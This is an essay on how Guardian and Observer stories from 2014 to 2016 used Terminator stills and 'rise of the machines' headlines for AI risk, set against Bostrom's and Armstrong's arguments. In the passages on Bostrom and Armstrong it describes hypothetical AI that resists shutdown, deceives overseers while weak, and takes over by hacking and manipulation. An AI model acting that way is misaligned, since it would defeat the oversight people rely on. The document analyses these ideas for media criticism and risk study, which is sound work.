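# Terminator imagery and headline framing in Guardian and Observer stories on AI risk, 2014–2016

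## What the risk argument said, and how newspapers choose pictures and headlines

The Guardian is a British daily newspaper, and the Observer was its Sunday sister paper in the 2010s. Between 2014 and 2016, both ran stories on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A number of them carried a Terminator still (a frame or publicity photograph from one of the Terminator films, in which machines try to wipe out humanity), and some of the headlines described robots as "rising". Other stories carried portraits, stills from other films or sober headlines, and nobody seems to have counted them all.

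Choosing a picture or headline is a form of framing, in which an editor emphasises some aspects of a subject so that readers understand it in a particular way. A picture of the Terminator above an article on AI risk encourages readers to take the film as a guide to the danger. Whether the film is a good guide depends on what the people in the article feared. The best-known statement of that fear in these years was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

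### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in Britain in July 2014. A superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Bostrom argued that building one would create an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*, sets out the book's reasoning with page references.

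The argument starts from the claim that such machines are possible, perhaps within decades. Bostrom and a colleague had surveyed AI experts, whose median answer gave a 50% probability of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century. Software also has advantages over brains, since its owners can copy it, edit it and give it more memory. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as optimisation power (the effort that goes into making the system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the next improvement is). Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power grows as the system gets smarter, and progress could become very quick. A single project might then get so far ahead of its rivals that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were.

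Two further claims explain why the goals would matter so much. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, because intelligence measures how well an agent achieves its goals, not whether they are worth achieving. Brundage gives the example of a person as clever as Einstein whose only aim in life is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person would be odd, but the idea is not contradictory, and designers of a machine can combine abilities and aims as they like. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different systems would probably all try to stay in operation, keep their goals unchanged, get smarter, improve their technology and gather resources, because these things are useful for almost any purpose.

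Together, these two points mean that harm can follow from a goal nobody would call evil. Bostrom's standard example is a machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Chen (2014) describes how the machine begins by collecting clips, then improves its own algorithm because a smarter machine would get more of them. As its power grows, it buys clips, steals them, and may eventually turn the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press, Bostrom explained why the machine would also have a reason to eliminate humans. They might switch it off, which would mean fewer clips, and their bodies contain atoms that it could make into clips.

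A reader, Martin Tornberg, objected under the interview that no superhuman intelligence would want this, since it is "not even a remotely intelligent goal". The orthogonality thesis answers him by establishing that a brilliant machine *could* have a stupid goal, but it leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. Bostrom's case for worry also depends on the claim that most goals, including many that sound kind, would go wrong in a similar way if a capable enough system took them literally. His colleague Stuart Armstrong, who objected to the Terminator comparison, gave the example of an AI told to keep people "safe and happy", which might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

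Bostrom told Oxford University Press that the concern "has nothing in particular to do with robotics", because a system with no direct way to affect the physical world might still manipulate people into acting for it. He also doubted that people could simply switch off a superintelligence. He argued that even the Internet, which has no will of its own and no ability to plan, lacks an obvious off-switch, and that a superintelligence would foresee the attempt and take precautions.

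Experts who rejected the argument mostly disputed its claim about speed. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence is a collection of many separate mental tools, so there is "no one place to improve it" and no plausible way for one project to outrun the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book chapter by chapter, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology strongly speeds its progress, which weakens the claim that more effort would lead to an intelligence explosion. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that growing complexity might limit machines, perhaps in the same way it limits human brains. Brundage thought the book showed that the problem deserved serious research, but that it "hardly settles the issue" of a rapid takeover. These disputes about rates and limits are difficult to illustrate with a photograph.

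### The two machines in the films

James Cameron's *The Terminator* came out in 1984. By 2024 the story spanned six films and a television series. *The Terminator* (2024), a review in the American magazine *Reason*, called AI "synonymous with Skynet" for anyone who knows popular culture.

Skynet is a computer network that runs the defences of the United States. In the second film, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. It responds by firing nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back. Machines then hunt the survivors. By 2029 a human resistance under John Connor has nearly won, so Skynet sends a robot back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother before he is born.

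That robot is the Terminator, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. It has a metal skeleton under living skin, and it is strong, armed and able to pass for a man. It stalks and shoots people, but Skynet decided to exterminate humanity. Skynet is almost never visible. It first appears on screen in *Terminator Salvation* (2009), mostly as a woman's face on a monitor. Anyone looking for a striking still from the series will therefore end up with the robot, which has less in common with Bostrom's machine than Skynet does.

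| | Terminator films | Bostrom's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Humanoid robots do much of the killing; Skynet is a network | None needed; software could work through people and equipment |
| Motive | Skynet sees all humans as a threat and sets out to exterminate them | No hatred; people stand in the way of some other goal, or are useful material |
| Intelligence | Skynet outwits its makers but loses a war to human fighters | Far above human, so its plans would very likely work |
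| Time travel | Drives the plot | Absent |
| Being switched off | Skynet answers the attempt with nuclear war | The system expects the attempt and prevents it, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off |

Defenders of the film comparison can point to the overlap in the bottom row, since a network that attacks because its operators tried to switch it off is close to instrumental convergence. The overlap does not extend to what follows in the films. Asked whether the future would be like *Terminator*, Bostrom answered with what he calls "good-story bias": novels and films can only explore scenarios that entertain, which require humanlike heroes, mounting difficulties and an enemy with a fatal flaw. He thought it much more likely that nothing unusual would happen until everyone was suddenly dead. No studio would film that scenario, so newspapers would have no stills of it to print.

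Headline writers have reused one phrase from the series, "Rise of the Machines", the subtitle of the third film (2003). That film's plot is a little closer to Bostrom's argument than those of the earlier films, since the heroes go looking for Skynet's central core and learn that there isn't one, only software spread across computers everywhere. But headline writers borrow only the subtitle, and "rise" suggests a revolt, whereas the paperclip machine does what its makers asked.

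### Who writes the headline and who picks the picture

Newspaper reporters usually don't write the headlines or captions for their stories. According to *Editorial newspaper roles* (2024), a list from the Guardian Foundation, the charity linked to the paper, the reporter obtains information and writes the story. A copy sub-editor then corrects it, cuts it to fit the page and writes the headline, the caption and the standfirst (a summary of a sentence or two between the headline and the article). A picture editor commissions photographers and selects the pictures. A designer fits everything onto the page, another sub-editor checks the first one's work, and the duty editor has the final say. The list dates from a decade after the earliest stories covered here and describes a print newsroom, so it is a guide to the usual division of labour but doesn't prove who did what on a given day.

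Outside contributors are in much the same position. In 2020 the Guardian's website illustrated a column by Owen Jones with a photograph of the wrong musician, Kano instead of Wiley. *Picture mix-ups at Guardian and BBC blamed on Covid-19 remote working* (Tobitt, 2020) reports that the paper's readers' editor, who handles complaints, traced the mistake to a production journalist working alone at home.

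The Guardian had a stated standard for headlines. In November 2011 it ran a front-page headline saying that Mark Duggan, whose shooting by police had set off riots across England that summer, "was not armed". Investigators had found only that there was no forensic evidence he was holding a gun. The police complaints commission protested soon after the story went online. Editors agreed to change the subheading but defended the headline, which they corrected six days after publication. iMediaEthics' *Guardian Corrects Headline, Readers' Editor Says Newspaper was too Slow* quotes Chris Elliott, then the readers' editor, as writing that headlines exist to draw readers in but "should never mislead about what is in the text". Full Fact (2021), a British fact-checking charity, later coined the word "edlines" for headlines that fail this test, because editors or sub-editors often write them.

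Elliott's rule is easier to apply to the Duggan headline than to the Terminator. "Was not armed" is a factual claim that a reader can check against the article. A joke about rising machines makes no such definite claim, and an honestly captioned film still doesn't deceive readers about its source. If the still misleads, it does so by association, which a corrections column is poorly suited to address.

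The choice of picture also depends on what is available. Agencies license news photographs and large libraries of stock images, including film stills, and few newspapers can do without them. The Independent, another British paper, defended its use of stock pictures by saying it had no "vast bank of photographers standing by" for every story. Abstract subjects are the hardest to illustrate. In *Errors and Omissions*, a column about The Independent's own mistakes, the letters editor described a personal finance article on property trusts as protection against a falling stock market. The picture editor had thought of protection and buildings, and chose a medieval castle in Skipton. An article about software that does not yet exist poses the same problem, and the Terminator serves the same purpose as the castle. Bangladesh Post's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears* says that picture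 editors "routinely" put the robot's chrome skull on articles about AI, though it offers no count.

### The Cambridge stories of 2012

There is a small count from two years before Bostrom's book. In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded by the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (betterthanwell, 2012), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people had discussed AI risk for years, linked to 16 of the resulting news stories. Another user, Manfred, went through them and found that eight had a picture from the Terminator films and 11 mentioned *Terminator* in the text. The only story with no such picture and no written reference to Schwarzenegger or to HAL, the murderous computer of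 *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was the New Scientist's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012).

Half is a high share, but the sample is weak. The 16 links were one person's "small selection" at a time when Google News listed 119 sources, and Manfred did not say which eight had the pictures. The Guardian ran a short piece by Rees himself. One commenter pointed out it mentioned the Terminator only in its header, while Rees's text explained existential risk without science fiction and said more about dangers other than AI. The piece's web address ends in "cambridge-university-terminator-studies".

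A story's Terminator imagery could contradict the risk argument it quoted. Fox News' *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University*, which came from the British tabloid The Sun, mentioned "the genocidal Skynet system". A few paragraphs later it quoted Price, who feared handing control of the planet to intelligences "simply indifferent to us and to things we consider valuable". Bostrom's argument also concerns indifference, not a desire to kill people. The centre also planned to study climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology, none of which a robot illustrates.

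Those closest to the subject differed in how much they minded the Terminator references. betterthanwell could have accepted Hollywood references if journalists had separated Skynet, which was "not completely far-fetched", from the humanoid hunter, which was "worse than useless". A commenter called RomeoStevens thought curious readers would start with the Terminator and move on to more accurate ideas. Rees was cheerful about it. When Brooke Gladstone of WNYC Studios, a New York radio producer, remarked that the media love stories of imminent destruction, he replied that this was especially so with robots and the Terminator to illustrate them: "That's had all the ingredients of a good story." He said he had been amazed at how positive the response was. In the same interview he worried that the risks most appealing to journalists may be the least probable.

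### What survives of the pages

Evidence of which picture ran with a story is less reliable than it looks, because web pages change. According to Patrick (2008), in *Guardian readers editor explains web corrections policy*, the paper fixed very minor errors online without notice and allowed corrections to web-only stories until midnight on the day of publication. Editors could also replace pictures without notice. In March 2016, a Guardian story about British military vehicles for Bulgaria's border police carried an agency photograph whose caption described Romanian migrants. A reader complained that it implied a wave of Romanian migration into Bulgaria, and the editors agreed and replaced it within hours. According to The Guardian's *Allegations of bias, factual errors and queries. All in a day's work* (2016), they added no footnote because they had acted so fast, so without that column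 later visitors to the page would not know the picture had changed.

Dates and captions can also differ between copies of a story. The printer-friendly version of the Cambridge story at Fox News credits two images to Orion Pictures, the distributor of the first Terminator film, but describes neither. It is dated 22 October 2015, almost three years after betterthanwell linked to the story. Another copy has only the text. Guardian and Observer stories are harder still to check, because the same article could have different headlines and pictures in print and online, and some captions survive only in copies that other outlets syndicated. A still from a Terminator film on an archived page is therefore good evidence that the picture once ran with the story, but weaker evidence of what readers saw on the morning it was published.

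## 2014: a Terminator picture on a profile of Ray Kurzweil, and the first objections

### The Kurzweil profile

On 22 February 2014, five months before Bostrom's book came out, the Observer published a profile of Ray Kurzweil by Carole Cadwalladr, a feature writer and novelist. Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, had joined Google as a director of engineering in late 2012. His best-known prediction is the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. The headline was "Are the robots about to rise?", the standfirst described the singularity as a "Terminator-like moment", and the picture was a Terminator still.

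Kurzweil expects machines to become cleverer than people, as they do in the Terminator films, but he thinks people will be much better off for it. According to a summary of the interview by Dice, a careers site for technology workers, he forecasts that computers will match human abilities by 2029 and far exceed them by 2045, and that many people alive today could live forever with the help of those computers and new medicine. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, and nuclear war follows.

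Kurzweil told Cadwalladr that his job was to teach computers to understand language. He drew a comparison with Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which had read 200 million pages but was, he said, "a pretty weak reader on each page". If Watson read that John had sold his red Volvo to Mary, it would match patterns in the words without recognising that the car now belonged to Mary. Kurzweil wanted Google's computers to understand such meaning across tens of billions of pages, so that people could search by meaning and hold a conversation with the search engine. This work did not involve robots, though an editor defending the headline could have pointed out that Google had recently been buying robotics companies.

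Two trade sites wrote up the same interview, crediting it to the Guardian because its website also carries Observer stories. Search Engine Land's *Ray Kurzweil's Job At Google* led with the plan to beat Watson and used a Creative Commons photograph of Kurzweil. The usual excuse for film stills is that software is hard to photograph, which is weak here because the profile was about a person and a free portrait of him existed. The Observer did, however, have to interest a wider audience than Search Engine Land, which was writing for people who work in search. Dice also concentrated on language and used a stock image, but ended with a joke that the machines of 2045 won't find Terminator jokes funny.

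The British writer Calum Chace recommended Cadwalladr's article to his readers as "still worth a read" despite "the obligatory Terminator photo". He presumed the sub-editor had added the photo, though on most papers a picture editor would have had at least as much say. Chace also recalled the broadcaster Andrew Marr's advice that the answer to a question in a headline is usually "No".

Cadwalladr's own text, however, mentions both Skynet and the Terminator. Whoever on the production staff chose the still took a reference already in the article and made it the first thing readers saw.

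### Elon Musk names the film

Sometimes the person in the news made the Terminator comparison. CNBC interviewed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, on 17 June 2014 (the date given by the AI research firm Emerj). Musk said he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, to keep an eye on the technology, which he thought could be dangerous. The hosts were surprised, and he replied, "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator" (quoted in Fortune, 2017). The Guardian reported the remark, and it was reasonable for the paper to mention the film because Musk had named it himself.

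Emerj thought Musk was partly joking, but Musk also used the film to make a point about builders being taken by surprise, which is part of Bostrom's argument too. He said the people who built the AI in *Terminator* hadn't expected that outcome, and he compared them to the characters in the Monty Python sketch who don't expect the Spanish Inquisition. When asked what anyone could do about the danger, he said he didn't know. Anyone who caught only the words "like Terminator" would have thought of Schwarzenegger and missed the point about the builders.

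By October Musk was making a more exact argument. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, reported Musk's example of a rapidly self-improving system that has the job of getting rid of spam and might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. This is the paperclip argument applied to a more familiar machine, and it doesn't involve anyone building a weapon. Geier nevertheless introduced it with HAL, Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix*, although the photograph came from a news agency.

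Musk's most quoted remark of the year followed on 24 October, when he answered a student's question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him as saying that AI was "probably" the biggest existential threat, "if I were to guess". He also wanted some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. CSER, the Cambridge centre whose launch had prompted the Terminator stories of 2012, quotes him as saying that with AI "we're summoning the demon". He described a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control it. His point was about overconfidence, but the demon is at least as misleading an image as a killer robot, because it is malicious and Bostrom's machine is not.

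The Guardian's headline was "Elon Musk: artificial intelligence is our biggest existential threat". It didn't mention robots rising, and it was sober compared with the Kurzweil profile. But it was still inaccurate, because it left out Musk's qualifiers "if I were to guess" and "probably", as did the Live Science headline. Chris Elliott's rule against misleading headlines covers this kind of omission.

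### A sceptic and an explainer

In August the Observer had published *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (Winfield, 2014), in which the British roboticist Alan Winfield argued that the fear of runaway machines was mistaken. The news site Robohub linked to the article with a summary that described "doomsayers" as believing that machines "like Terminator's Skynet" will grow ever cleverer until they reach a singularity, and ended "They're wrong."

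This is a fairly careful use of the film. The summary refers to the network and its growing intelligence, and leaves out the killer robot. But it also presents Skynet as what people worried about AI believe in, at a time when some of them were complaining about the comparison. A reader could conclude that finding *Terminator* far-fetched is enough to answer Bostrom.

Within eight months, articles had used the same films to introduce Kurzweil's hopes, Musk's fears and Winfield's dismissal of such fears. The three men disagreed on nearly every relevant question, so a reader who glanced at the page and saw a reference to *Terminator* could not have told which position the article would take.

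Alex Hern accurately explained Bostrom's reasoning in the Guardian that November, but his article still carried film stills. They came from *Ex Machina*, in which a programmer tests a humanlike robot, and *AI*, Steven Spielberg's 2001 film about a robot boy. These pictures dropped the Terminator's guns but kept the humanoid body, which Bostrom's reasoning doesn't need. *Ex Machina* fits that reasoning better than *Terminator* in one respect, because its robot escapes by manipulating a man's feelings, and Bostrom expected a confined system to manipulate people. Few readers could have made that connection, because the film did not reach British cinemas until January 2015.

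### Armstrong's objection

Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong made the clearest objection of 2014 to the Terminator comparison. Armstrong (2014) began *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* by claiming that the risks from AI "in no way resemble the popular image of the Terminator". The film's monster is strong, armoured, implacable and very hard to destroy, but it lacks the one quality that people should worry about, extreme intelligence.

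Armstrong compared humans with chimpanzees to show why intelligence matters more than armour. The human brain is not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, yet there are billions of humans with developed industry and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees with basic wooden tools. Humans now decide whether many other species survive, and they did not gain that power by being stronger than chimpanzees.

Armstrong then argued that machines could gain the same kind of advantage over people. Once computers can do a task at a human level, they tend to become far better at it soon afterwards, as they did with long division and chess. An AI that was pure software could also copy itself, train each copy in a different skill at computer speed, and link the copies into a committee, as if Edison, Plato and Napoleon were working together. He suggested that such a system might gain power by predicting the stock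 market, hacking most of the world's computers, running economies that came to depend on it, or acting as everyone's personal assistant and manipulating "the planet one human at a time".

This step has the least support. Long division and chess are single tasks with fixed rules, and success at them doesn't establish that a machine would pull away just as quickly at everything. Robin Hanson's view that intelligence is a large collection of separate tools is an objection to this inference. Armstrong did not claim to be certain of it, but he thought the probabilities were too high for anyone to dismiss the risk.

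Armstrong argued that power alone would not make the system dangerous, and illustrated this with a spam filter, an example Musk used two months later. A very powerful filter might stop spam by killing all the spammers, shutting down the Internet, or killing everyone. An AI that had to raise happiness, as measured by surveys, might publicly execute anyone who reported being unhappy. People take "filter out the spam" to include "and don't kill everyone", but a programmer would have to spell that out, which is surprisingly hard to do precisely. Even if the machine worked out what its makers had meant, it would still act on the goal it had, because understanding the intended goal would give it no reason to switch.

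The last step is about deception. A system that is still weak can't achieve its goal if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to hide what it would do with more power and assure everyone that all is well. A period of good behaviour is therefore hard to rely on as evidence of safety.

Armstrong's own article was presented using the conventions he objected to. It first appeared on The Conversation, a site for articles by academics, and the science news site Phys.org republished it. The headline described it as a guide to "the rise of the intelligent machines". Although the first paragraph dismisses the robot's body, the caption to the first picture was a joke about what the machines would look like: "I thought they'd look a bit more like Scarlett Johansson". Johansson had voiced an AI in the film *Her* the previous year.

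### Skynet without the robot

The fullest reply to objections like Armstrong's came eight years later on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the pseudonymous writer skluug (2022) reduced the case for worry to two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Both are true of Skynet. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". It doesn't loathe anyone, although the journalist Kelsey Piper had said in an interview that fictional robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity", and plenty of other people who dislike the comparison say something similar.

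*The case for Terminator analogies*, published in Slow Boring a few weeks later by the American journalist Matthew Yglesias, took up the argument but limited it to Skynet. Yglesias agreed that anyone who expects an android in a leather jacket to start shooting people has misunderstood the danger. He thought the part worth discussing was Skynet's decision to launch a nuclear war.

Skynet fits Armstrong's account of rapid improvement quite well, since in the second film it "begins to learn at a geometric rate", but it fits his account of goals less closely. Yglesias read the first film as the story of a system told to eliminate threats that then counts all of humanity as one. That would make Skynet similar to Armstrong's spam filter, although viewers never learn what its instructions were. The second film is further from Armstrong's account, because Skynet fights when people try to kill it,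 which might suggest that they would have been safe if they had left it alone. Armstrong's spam filter would kill everyone without provocation, as a way of finishing its job.

The second film doesn't support the comparison on deception, because Skynet's operators notice what is happening and panic, whereas Armstrong's machine would have kept them calm. The third film is closer, because Skynet spreads a computer virus and the military gives it control of the defence network to stop the virus.

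Skynet also largely lacks extreme intelligence, the quality Armstrong cared about most. The soldier calls it "a new order of intelligence", but as skluug conceded, the machines never do anything particularly clever, and the war is a broadly fair fight. For skluug, this makes the real risk "worse than Terminator", which is a reasonable answer to how much we should worry but less useful for understanding how an AI could win. Armstrong's "in no way resemble" is, then, too strong for Skynet but about right for the character Schwarzenegger plays.

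Newspapers printed pictures of that character, but Yglesias said the relevant part of the story was "the bit that happens offscreen", which a film still can't show. His defence of the comparison works in conversation, where the speaker can immediately add that androids with shotguns aren't the worry. A photograph would need a caption to make that clear.

In the original post, skluug also suggested that people reject the comparison mainly because they fear sounding silly, and called this reasoning "fundamentally dishonest". The post's second objection was that the tactic could backfire, since an expert who says "not like Terminator" and then describes machines wiping out humanity will sound confused or evasive. After readers replied, skluug withdrew part of the charge as too idealistic, because busy people often decide from a first impression whether an idea deserves attention.

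The same readers pressed the point about robots. They worried that someone who pictures an army of androids may conclude that the world will be safe as long as nobody builds one, when the danger Armstrong described could come from a program with no body. In response, skluug accepted that failing to deal with robots was the post's most glaring omission, and that a takeover by humanoid robots was a particularly unlikely route. But skluug thought such a takeover was at least easy to visualise, while "no, not like Terminator" might leave people with nothing in their minds at all.

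## 2015: Terminator stills on two open letters, and how researchers responded

### The research letter

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with dangers from powerful technology, announced a four-paragraph open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily and might help to end disease and poverty, and that researchers should work out how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including the founders of DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

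The Guardian reported the letter on 12 January under a sober headline that used the letter's own word, "pitfalls". It illustrated the story with a Terminator still, captioned with a question about avoiding a "Terminator" scenario. The headline and still on the 2014 Kurzweil profile had matched, but here a picture that suggested a war with robots accompanied a headline that suggested a story about research policy.

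The letter's requests are in a companion document with the same title, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). The short-term requests begin with economic research on which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what governments should do for the people who lose them. The next requests concern law and ethics. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, their makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits, so lawyers needed to settle who was liable. Other requests concern whether autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention) could obey the laws of war, and whether anyone could enforce a ban on them.

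The document lists four short-term problems for computer scientists. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure the specification is the right one. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could meet its specification perfectly by repeatedly dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. Security means keeping out attackers. Control means that people can still correct the system once it is running, or in the document's words, "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

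The long-term requests apply the same four headings to machines that might one day outdo people at most mental tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that a more than negligible chance of such machines was enough to justify some research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They did not say such machines were likely. Under "control" they took up Bostrom's point about the off-switch and asked for research on "corrigible" systems, which would let people switch them off or change them. They also wanted research on the intelligence explosion, though they quoted an earlier panel of AI experts who had expressed "overall skepticism" about it.

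The caption's question had some connection to the letter, because Skynet resists shutdown and one part of the companion document is about machines that might do the same. The document's long-term requests take up nearly as much space as its short-term ones, but most of them concern mathematical proofs, ways for machines to learn human values, and computer security. The document also discusses labour economics and vacuum cleaners, which readers would not have expected from the caption.

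### Selman and Krakovna object to the coverage

Within days, some of the people behind the letter were unhappy with the press. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused journalists of turning a mild document into a call to protect humanity from machines. It criticized the technology site CNET and the BBC by name but did not mention the Guardian. It complained of headlines that conjure up "skeletal androids stomping human skulls underfoot", an image close to the opening of *Terminator 2*. The Guardian's headline used no such imagery, but its picture came from the Terminator series.

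Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University who had contributed to both documents, told Popular Science that the press always went for "this really extreme angle of superintelligence". He called it "one angle that you could worry about" but said it was not a big worry for researchers like him. Selman was more concerned about systems that pursue a broad goal in unexpected ways. One example in the article is a mortgage company's software that digs too deep into an applicant's data and breaks privacy law.

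Selman also gave a technical reason for doubting an intelligence explosion. He thought people new to the field confuse what is possible in principle with what is possible in practice, and assume that more computing power will bring an explosive increase in ability. But the difficulty of a problem can grow faster than the available resources, because "suddenly you have 20 times the variables". In Bostrom's terms, Selman expected recalcitrance to stay high. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She had wanted the letter to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people".

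Their complaint is fair about emphasis, but journalists had not invented the subject. The companion document covers superintelligence, and several signatories were famous for worrying about it. After Musk promised $10 million for research that the institute would administer, Popular Science updated its article to admit that it had "underplayed" the institute's interest in superintelligence. Not everyone at the institute seemed upset by the coverage. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, gave readers a sample of it that included the BBC and CNET, and did not complain about either.

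Selman's objection also differs from the one Armstrong made the year before, although both men signed the letter. Armstrong thought superintelligence was a grave danger that the Terminator misrepresented, while Selman thought it was a remote danger that drew attention from more pressing ones. Replacing the robot with an accurate illustration of Bostrom's argument would have answered Armstrong's objection but not Selman's.

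### "AI: will the machines ever rise up?"

The same newspapers also published academics who disliked talk of a takeover. In February, an AI expert at the University of Bath said in The Observer's *Artificial intelligence can scientists stop negative outcomes* (2015) that it was wrong to think of AI as alien, because "AI just makes us smarter". On 12 June, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Sheffield, wrote The Guardian's *How to Prevent Creeping Artificial Intelligence Becoming Creepy* (2015). He began with films, but chose friendly machines: the computer in *Star Trek* and JARVIS in *Iron Man*. He thought real computers matched them in knowledge and calculating power but had less emotional intelligence than a dog.

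Lawrence worried about AI that people don't notice, which would be hard to illustrate with a film still. Learning algorithms already ranked Facebook posts, placed Google's adverts and chose Amazon's recommendations. He called this "creeping AI", and thought it would become creepy once it second-guessed people who had no idea where its knowledge came from or what its motives were.

Two weeks later the Guardian published "AI: will the machines ever rise up?", a feature by its science editor, Ian Sample. The occasion was *Humans*, a Channel 4 drama set in a near future where humanlike robots do routine work and the people they displace are angry. But the picture was from *Terminator Genisys*, the fifth film in the series, which was about to open in cinemas. The caption described the film's world as science fiction.

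That caption is the most careful of the three, because anyone who read it learned not to take the picture as a forecast. But it leaves unclear why the picture was used at all. A still from *Humans* would have suited the occasion, and a robot handing out flyers is closer to the research letter's worries about jobs. The newspaper probably used the *Terminator* still because a new film in the series was in the news and its publicity pictures were easy to get.

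The article itself was cautious. Sample's interviewees included Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London who had signed the research letter and commented on its companion document, and Nigel Shadbolt, a professor of AI at Southampton. The American political site Hot Air published an extract on 27 June in *Will the machines ever rise up?* (2015). In it, Sample reported that DeepMind had taken "baby steps" towards general intelligence with a program that taught itself *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. Shadbolt stressed how far there was to go, saying that brilliant people talked about general intelligence "as if it's only two decades away" but that a tour of the algorithms would show "how much they are not doing".

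By late 2026, just over halfway through those two decades, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Shadbolt's remark fairly described the programs of 2015, but it has been a poor guide to later progress.

Shadbolt did not think AI was harmless, either. Asked in effect whether people could build systems that threaten human existence, he answered, "Of course we can." He thought disaster could come if people inadvertently gave such systems control over parts of their lives and the systems then did something unexpected. That doesn't require the machines to "rise up", so even the interviewee who was most sceptical about progress described a danger that didn't fit the headline.

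*Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence* (Jones, 2015) offers some evidence on whether the feature's use of the Terminator was typical. Sean Jones, a master's student at the University of Alberta, collected 340 articles from 2014 that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence" from the websites of four newspapers. The Guardian's site supplied 68 of them. Jones judged half of the Guardian's articles to be rich in argument about AI's good or bad outcomes, a higher share than at any of the other three papers. He wrote that it was difficult to find an article in any publication without a film reference in its text or photograph, and that combative headlines "almost always" went with a mention of *Terminator*.

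Jones gave no counts to support these strong claims. He also worked alone, and his sample ends before any of the three stories discussed here. His explanation is more useful than his estimate. He noticed that many articles use "artificial intelligence" in the headline or first few paragraphs and then switch to "robot", because a physical thing is easier to write about, and to fear, than an abstract one. Pictures have this problem from the start, since they have to show something physical. Jones also found no reference in his sample to a film, programme or book in which AI is a good thing, which makes Lawrence's choice of JARVIS unusual.

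### The weapons letter

The third story, by Samuel Gibbs in the Guardian on 27 July, reported that more than 1,000 researchers and technologists had called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons in an open letter. The Future of Life Institute had helped to organise this letter too. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, and that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by 29 July. The Guardian again used a Terminator still, this time with a caption saying that such weapons were "as depicted within the Terminator sci-fi franchise".

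The film does fit autonomous weapons better than it fits superintelligence, because Bostrom's machine needs no body, while a weapon has to be able to hurt someone. The signatories were writing about weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", as Schwarzenegger's character does. Their example was an armed quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, that hunts for and kills people who meet "certain pre-defined criteria". The Terminator's criterion in the first film is a name and a city, so it works its way through the women called Sarah Connor in the Los Angeles phone book.

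The signatories feared the people who would use autonomous weapons, whereas the Terminator acts for Skynet, which is itself a machine. They argued that the weapons would need no rare or expensive materials, so every major military power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. A quadcopter is frightening because it is cheap and works for whoever launches it, not because it is almost indestructible like the Terminator. Governments can also agree to ban such weapons, but a treaty would not have stopped Skynet.

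The July caption is therefore the worst of the three, although its picture was the most defensible. It made a claim about what the weapons look like, which a plain film credit would not have done, and a reader who checked the letter would find a small drone instead. Chris Elliott's rule against misleading headlines would apply quite easily if the paper extended it to captions.

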